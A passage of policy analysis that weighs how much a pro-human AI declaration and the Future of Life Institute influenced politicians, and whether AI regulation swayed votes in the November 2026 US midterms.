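All of these might well have happened without the Declaration, though it could have helped a little by making a nervous politician feel less alone. When Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, he said that the American people and "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future, which is close to the demand for public buy-in. Axios observed that his position doesn't fit neatly on the left or the right. A list signed by both Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon might make such a position safer for a senator, but Bannon had already signed the 2025 statement, so Sanders didn't need the Declaration to know that he wouldn't be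 alone.

California legislators weakened Adam's Law before passing it. If the Declaration had had a large effect, they would probably have strengthened the bill instead.

FLI has had more visible influence than the declaration. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI five days after the launch. The two sides must have been talking before then, so he was probably responding to FLI's staff and their offer of help rather than to the declaration's 33 principles. FLI can also point to the calls world leaders made at the United Nations in September to rein in the race to superintelligence. It has lobbied governments about advanced AI for years, though those leaders had many other advisers.

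### The November midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Two days later Michael Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, wrote in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters in "both ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and punished those who took money from Silicon Valley.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also from November, was more sceptical, concluding that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The two accounts are partly compatible, because candidates who supported AI rules could have won for other reasons. Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year, so those who talked about AI would often have won without mentioning it.

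Kleinman doesn't name any candidates or give figures, so his claim is difficult to check. One test would be to compare candidates from the same party in similar districts. Suppose one Democrat campaigned on AI and did nine points better than the party's previous candidate, while another never mentioned AI and did eight points better. Most of the first candidate's gain would then be due to the national swing, and AI might account for one point. A researcher would need many such pairs, since a one-point difference could easily come from a better candidate or a local scandal.

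Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups in favour of AI safety did well. This somewhat supports Kleinman's case, but a group's record depends on which candidates it backs. A fund that backs 20 candidates, each with an 80% chance of winning, can expect 16 victories even if its money makes no difference.

His best evidence is local opposition to data centres. He accuses companies of forcing them on "unwilling communities", and voters did oppose the industry in nearly all the ballot measures about them. Those votes were directly about AI infrastructure, so nobody has to guess how much the issue mattered to voters. But a person could vote against a data centre without caring whether humans keep control of AI.

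The result could help the signers even if most voters were thinking about something else. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, and the law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democratic committee chairs can make AI executives testify without Trump's approval. Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses to pass a law he opposes, and therefore Republican votes. A union is unlikely to win many Republican votes by itself, but Bannon, Glenn Beck and the evangelical signers might if they are willing to support the same bill.
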